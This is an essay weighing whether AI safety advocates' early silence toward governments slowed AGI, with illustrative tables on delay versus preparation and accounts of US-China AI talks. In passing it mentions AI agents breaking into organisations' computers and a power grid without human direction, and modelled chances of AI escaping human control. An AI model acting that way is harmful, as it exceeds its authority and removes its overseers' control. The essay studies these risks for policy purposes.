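Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, there is some evidence of how governments behave when they take frontier AI seriously. Mostly they have tried to help their own companies win. In January 2025 Trump stood beside Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for private investors to finance up to $500 billion of data centres. That November he launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the programme is less alarming than that suggests. The administration has wavered on allowing chip sales to China. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip, then let them resume later that year.

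The same governments set up testing bodies in London, Washington and Brussels, though with much less money. None has publicly started its own project to build AGI. The closest Washington has come to planning one is the advisory commission's 2024 recommendation, which Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" may have encouraged.

This record weakens the fear that a government alerted to AI can only respond by racing. A large caveat is that these governments took notice when several companies were already close to the frontier, so subsidising or regulating those companies was easier than starting from nothing.

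Whether a rival has to race depends on what it thinks winning would mean. Katja Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not a classic arms race, in which a country can hope to get ahead and win. The winner may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying can make a country lose. She compared this to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than someone else would. A country's best choice depends on how much safety it gains by going slower, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond.

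Grace showed that a well-informed government might have good reason to hold back, but not that it would. Several AI companies are racing in the belief that they are more careful than their rivals. Still, as Grace pointed out, governments can talk to each other and make commitments, and the United States and China have begun to do a little of this.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling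 the technology AI.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without human direction, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But Stephen Wu, an investor, said the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a treaty to control AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump felt free to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead, which suggests that the talks could suffer if China caught up.

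The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the US had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

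Neither side had stopped competing. Days before the meeting, Washington had again moved to restrict China's access to AI technology. Earlier on the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, though Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also quotes him saying that "we have to be very careful" about its bad elements.

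Rivals can evidently race and talk about safety at the same time, but it is hard to say whether the United States and China would have done so in 2017. By the time Trump and Xi agreed on the channel, AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers, so the leaders had something more concrete to discuss than philosophers' warnings.

### How much time did silence buy?

Nobody can measure the delay, but the table gives a rough estimate by multiplying three guesses about what would have happened if the safety community had campaigned openly in Washington from 2016 until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The guesses are the chance that officials would have believed the campaigners, the chance that they would then have paid for a large AGI programme, and how much sooner AGI would have arrived as a result.

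| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the campaign convinces the US government that AGI is near and decisive | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a convinced government pays for a large AGI programme | one in three | one in two | two in three |
| How much sooner AGI arrives, including any response by a rival | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Average delay from staying silent | 3 days | 2 to 3 weeks | about 3 months |

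The chance of convincing the government was low because its own advisers and most of the AI profession thought AGI was decades away. But it wasn't close to zero, because campaigners could have shown officials GPT-3 from 2020, and officials were less dismissive in 2023 than the community had expected.

The estimated chance of a large programme is a compromise between Landau-Taylor's near certainty and what governments have done since 2023. Anyone who fully accepts his view can raise the highest estimate from two in three to 100%, which increases the longest average delay to nearly five months.

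The longest speed-up, two years, is roughly the time between the opening of the Summit supercomputer and the release of GPT-3. A government that trained a model like GPT-3 in 2018 would also have alerted companies and rivals. But it probably couldn't have kept the full two-year lead, because later models needed better chips and far more money, which took time to arrive no matter who was first.

The last row gives averages, but the true delay was most likely zero. On these guesses, there is a 2 to 13 per cent chance that silence prevented a government programme, in which case the delay may have been six months to two years. The net delay could even be negative if alarmed officials would have restrained companies instead of competing with them. These figures also leave out any loss of care that a race between states might have caused. A military programme would probably have been more secretive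 than OpenAI or DeepMind, and outsiders would have had less chance to find its mistakes.

The answer depends mostly on how persuadable officials were. Critics who think a few good briefings in 2017 would have changed government policy should also put more weight on the danger that those briefings would have started a race, while defenders who think nobody in Washington would have listened can't claim that the silence did much to prevent one.

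## Did the delay outweigh the costs?

Suppose the AI safety community had sent people to explain AGI to governments in 2018. Officials could have responded by starting a state programme, by preparing, or by doing nothing. The odds below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them:

- There is a 10 per cent chance of a state programme that brings AGI 24 months closer, which costs 2.4 months of delay on average.
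- There is a 25 per cent chance that states get 12 more months of useful preparation, an average gain of 3 months.
- There is a 65 per cent chance that officials ignore the visitors and nothing changes.

A month of delay is an extra month before AGI arrives. A month of preparation is a month in which a government has testers, legal powers or trusted advisers it would otherwise have lacked. Speaking to governments is worthwhile if 3 months of preparation are worth more than 2.4 months of delay, which means a month of preparation has to be worth more than 0.8 months of delay (2.4 ÷ 3).

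The table changes one guess at a time and holds the others fixed. The last column assumes that a month of preparation is worth the same as a month of delay.

| Guess | Starting value | Break-even at a lower value | Break-even at a higher value | Speaking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a state programme | 10% | 0.16 (at 2%) | 1.6 (at 20%) | above 12.5% |
| How much closer it brings AGI | 24 months | 0.2 (at 6 months) | 1.2 (at 36 months) | above 30 months |
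| Chance of useful preparation | 25% | 4 (at 5%) | 0.4 (at 50%) | below 20% |
| Preparation gained | 12 months | 3.2 (at 3 months) | 0.4 (at 24 months) | below 9.6 months |

If a month of preparation is worth the same as a month of delay, an error of a quarter in any one guess reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate the odds of an event that never happened with that accuracy. But if a month of preparation is worth five months of delay, speaking is better everywhere in the table, and if it is worth a tenth of a month, silence is better everywhere. The result therefore depends mainly on how much preparation is worth compared with delay.

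The loss of 2.4 months is also near the top of the last section's range. Using that section's middle estimate of two to three weeks instead lowers the break-even point to about 0.2.

Some preparation can't wait for superintelligence. Someone has to check whether a system is aligned before anyone relies on it, and a government without testers or legal powers has to take the company's word. This kind of preparation is an exception to an objection that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises to its own case for working early on the many problems AI could bring. The objection is that preparation has close to zero value, because if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems itself.

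It may not need many years either, since Britain built a testing team in less than a year. But Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and many legislatures take that long to pass one law.

### Are early and late months equal?

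The calculation gives a month of delay the same value in 2018 as just before AGI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the value depends enormously on timing. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment. But he thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likens learning about alignment from them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, months gained in 2018 were worth even less than months gained in 2023.

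A slowdown in 2023 would have held back the company Amodei runs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* points out that he did not sign that year's letter calling for a six-month pause. His own career also counts against the comparison with bacteria, because some knowledge from the early years carried over to much stronger systems. In 2017 he and Paul Christiano were among the researchers who trained programs on people's judgements of their behaviour, and OpenAI later used that method to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

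Amodei asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Alignment researchers may have had no good answer in 2023, but governments could have used the time to hire testers and pass laws.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to put a price on a month. His model covers only the final stretch, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The value of pausing for a month is

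*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is how much protective knowledge researchers gain in the month, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of spending another month with the current model. Gan measures danger on a scale where 1.386 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the start of the stretch, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes 0.117, or about 8 per cent of the danger ahead.

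Within this stretch, earlier is usually better, because new knowledge protects every later model. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power used to strengthen models moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. After about month 16, an ordinary pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains. Waiting helps noticeably only if both stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. When Gan triples the productivity and lets half the knowledge go out of date, the best start moves to month 9, but the gain over starting at once is only about three percentage points.

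The same formula can be applied to 2018, though Gan does not do this. All the danger was still ahead, and the models of the time were harmless, so *w* was practically zero and waiting a month did almost no harm. The value of that month depended on how much researchers could learn and how much of that would last. If they learned a tenth as much per month as they could at the start of the final stretch, and half of it later became useless, an early month was worth about a twentieth of a late one. Losing 24 early months would then be about as bad as losing five weeks near AGI.

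In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) goes further and suggests that early delay can do net harm. He expects safety research to make moderate progress before AGI, very rapid progress for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and fast progress for perhaps another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than we otherwise would and then pause briefly before using it fully. His argument is a reason to think that any delay the community's silence achieved was harmful, even though the people who stayed silent took the term "attention hazard" from him.

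Bostrom's conclusion depends partly on his considering only people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, so a month's delay would mean roughly five million deaths. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays to make extinction less likely, as Bostrom has argued elsewhere.

Extra months late in AI development are also hard to get, because a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leader and a follower, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race. If the leader pauses alone, it can do so for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance falls to 29 per cent. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 6.7 per cent, or to 26 per cent in a version where the last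 stage of AI development would take twice as long at full speed. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives similar figures, from 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work to 75 per cent with almost no effort. All these figures are informed guesses, and Greenblatt's plans differ in political will as well as time.

But if they are even roughly right, preparation can help bring about delay, because a government that can test models, inspect data centres and negotiate with Beijing is one of the few bodies that could arrange a slowdown when an extra month is most useful. The first calculation can be redone by assuming that preparation helps only by making a one-year slowdown near AGI more likely.

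If late months are worth 20 times as much as early ones, outreach in 2018 breaks even when successful preparation raises the chance of such a slowdown by four percentage points. If all months are worth the same, it has to raise the chance by 80 points. The lower figure assumes that a state programme would have sped up only the early stages. A race that continued to the end would also have shortened the late stages and made a joint pause much harder to agree on.

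### The danger of half persuading a government

Officials can also believe only part of what they hear. In 2025 a forum writer called this problem the "AGI awakeness valley of doom." The writer uses "awakeness" to mean how far a government believes superintelligence is possible, prioritizes it, understands that it might let one country dominate all others, and sees something about it as a threat to survival.

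The model starts with a government that pays little attention to AGI, where the danger is moderate. As the government learns how powerful AGI could be, it enters the valley, where the danger is greater because it fears that China will build AGI first. If the government goes on to understand that the AI itself could escape control, it has a reason to restrain everyone, including its own companies, and the world becomes safer than at the start. The writer doesn't know how safe is safe enough. The world might already be safe enough while the government pays little attention, in which case alerting it is a gamble with little to gain.

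Three routes lead to slower AI in this model:

- **General worries.** Voters angry about lost jobs, deepfakes or harm to children push politicians into rules that slow the industry. This can happen while the government hardly thinks about AGI, but the rules may cover only products on sale and leave research alone.
- **Fear of extinction.** A frightening accident or a frightened president makes politicians treat AI itself as the enemy. It works only if they don't conclude that the enemy is China.
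- **National security.** Generals decide that superintelligence in anyone's hands, including their own side's, threatens the country. They then want a treaty, or threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close. This is fragile, because it fails if one side believes that it can hide its data centres or protect them from attack.

At the worst stage of a government's growing awareness of AI, only the national security route remains open, so a campaigner should alert the government only if there is a good chance of getting it past that stage.

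President Trump's reaction to Amodei's request in September 2026 fits the model. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Both governments had heard a great deal about superintelligence by then, but each still worried mainly about the other.

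The rest of the model is less reliable because it treats knowledge of AGI's power and knowledge of its dangers as a single scale, although a government could learn about either first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, treats alerting officials to the power and alerting them to the danger as separate projects. Others doubt that anyone can explain the danger without also explaining the power. None of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration announced an AGI programme as a result, so governments can at least learn about the danger first.

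People within a government can also have different priorities. In November 2026, American voters' worries about AI and data centres helped change the majority in both houses of Congress, while the president was still talking about winning the AI race. So the route of raising general worries about AI was open during the race.

The least certain part of this argument is that governments would act safely once they understood the danger well enough, because no government has reached that point. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the American and Chinese governments acting so decisively that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, but as a recommendation, not a prediction. Nuclear history gives mixed evidence. American and Soviet leaders understood that the bomb could destroy them both, yet in 1946 they failed to put it under international control, and they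 went on to build tens of thousands. They did agree to limit missile defences, but only in 1972.

The first calculation can include a rough allowance for the valley. If the state programme, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, also brought secrecy and carelessness as harmful as losing another 12 months, the average loss would rise from 2.4 to 3.6 months and the break-even point from 0.8 to 1.2. If there were also a 1 per cent chance that officials were fully persuaded and delayed AGI by ten years, as in *AI 2040*, the average gain of 1.2 months would bring the break-even point back to 0.8. Small chances of very good or very bad outcomes can therefore matter as much as likelier outcomes, and they are the hardest to estimate.

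### 2015, 2018 or 2021?

A single verdict on the silence would hide how much the situation changed. The figures below are all illustrative, and those for 2018 are the same as the ones used above.

| Start of outreach | Chance of a state programme | Months closer | Chance of useful preparation | Months of preparation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3% | 36 | 10% | 12 | 0.9 |
| 2018 | 10% | 24 | 25% | 12 | 0.8 |
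| 2021 | 10% | 6 | 40% | 9 | 0.17 |

In 2015 hardly any official would have believed a warning about AI. If one had, a state programme would have had years to overtake a handful of private laboratories. A new government office would have had no general-purpose models to test and might have closed before it was needed.

By 2018 governments were excited about AI, and Congress was setting up the National Security Commission on AI. Both an AGI programme and useful preparation had become more likely, so the break-even point between the costs and benefits of silence hardly changes.

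The case for speaking was strongest in 2021. People could use GPT-3 to show officials what language models could do, the British government had written about AGI in its strategy, and the companies were far enough ahead that a state would have struggled to narrow the gap much. Even if a state programme could still have brought AGI 24 months closer, the break-even point would be 0.67, lower than in 2018. ControlAI later took 16 months to win the support of 125 British politicians. A group that began in the summer of 2021 would have had about that long before ChatGPT's release, although politicians would have been harder to persuade.

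### Public alarm, private briefings or a modest request

The form of the message mattered as well as its timing. A public campaign about extinction would have reached foreign governments as soon as domestic ones. Elon Musk's speech to the governors suggests it would also have led to few laws in 2017 or 2018. But it would have put the danger first, and only a public campaign could have involved voters.

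The person giving a private briefing could have corrected misunderstandings on the spot. But an official who heard that AI could win wars and might kill everyone could then have written a memo for a busy minister that mentioned only the wars. Even a careful briefing could therefore have convinced a government of AI's military value but not its danger.

An advocate could also have asked for a few testers, a duty to report accidents and a share of public computing power, without mentioning AGI. This probably would not have started a race, because officials could have accepted it for ordinary reasons. If the chance of an AGI programme is 1 per cent, the chance of useful preparation is 15 per cent and the other figures are the same as for 2018, the request is worth making as long as a month of preparation is worth at least 0.13 of a month of delay. The gain is smaller than from a successful full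 warning, but the request is worth making on almost any view of how valuable delay is.

Advisers who keep quiet about their main concern can look dishonest later, as some did in 2023. But an advocate could avoid most of that risk by making modest requests and answering honestly when asked about AGI.

The community partly took this middle course through Jason Matheny's think tank, the Washington fellowships and the Future of Life Institute's lobbying in Brussels. The subject was also never secret, as scholars wrote about it openly. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), whose first version dates from 2016, sets out what would make superintelligence an unusual political problem and what policymakers should therefore give extra weight to.

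Carrick Flynn, one of the three, also co-wrote the 2020 proposal on chipmaking equipment. The proposal was for security officials, while the paper on superintelligence appeared in an academic book on ethics. A few people could write both kinds of paper, but they did not present both subjects to the same official. Also, nobody spent years asking governments for testers.

### What people could have known

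The reticence could have been reasonable even if it turned out badly. Nobody in 2015 knew that a chatbot would set off a race between companies, as ChatGPT did, even if that race makes the silence towards governments look pointless in hindsight. Officials welcomed campaigners warmly in 2023, but that doesn't prove they would have done so in 2015.

There were good arguments for caution at the time. Most people working in AI thought AGI was far away, and the atomic bomb had shown what an alarmed government could do. The community could also break its silence later, but it couldn't make officials forget a warning they had already heard. That is a sound reason to wait when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor.

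Delay was a debatable goal. Three months before ChatGPT's release, McAleese (2022) argued in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time for alignment but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Powerful chips could also accumulate during a delay, making AI improve more suddenly when progress resumes. He concluded that delay tends to help if AI is a large part of the total risk. Most of the people who kept quiet believed that it was, so their position was at least consistent.

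The AI safety community's decision to wait is easier to excuse than how little it checked whether waiting still made sense. Its reasons for waiting were also reasons to find out when to stop, and sending a few people to legislators with a modest request would have carried little risk. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would have paid for such a team for decades.

The excuse for staying quiet became weaker still after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. People who had kept silent because they thought AGI was distant, or because they feared governments might start a race, had reason to reconsider once companies were visibly racing. There is little evidence that the community ever formally reviewed whether to stay silent, perhaps because nobody had made a formal decision to do so.

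It is not yet clear whether the silence turned out well, because AGI has not arrived. Much depends on what governments do during the period of AI development that Amodei wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but called for legislation that would require testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies and limit the speed at which AI improves itself. If legislators manage that in time, the missing years of preparation will have done little harm. If they are a few months too late, the loss of those years will look very harmful, and a few weeks' delay won earlier would hardly make up for it.
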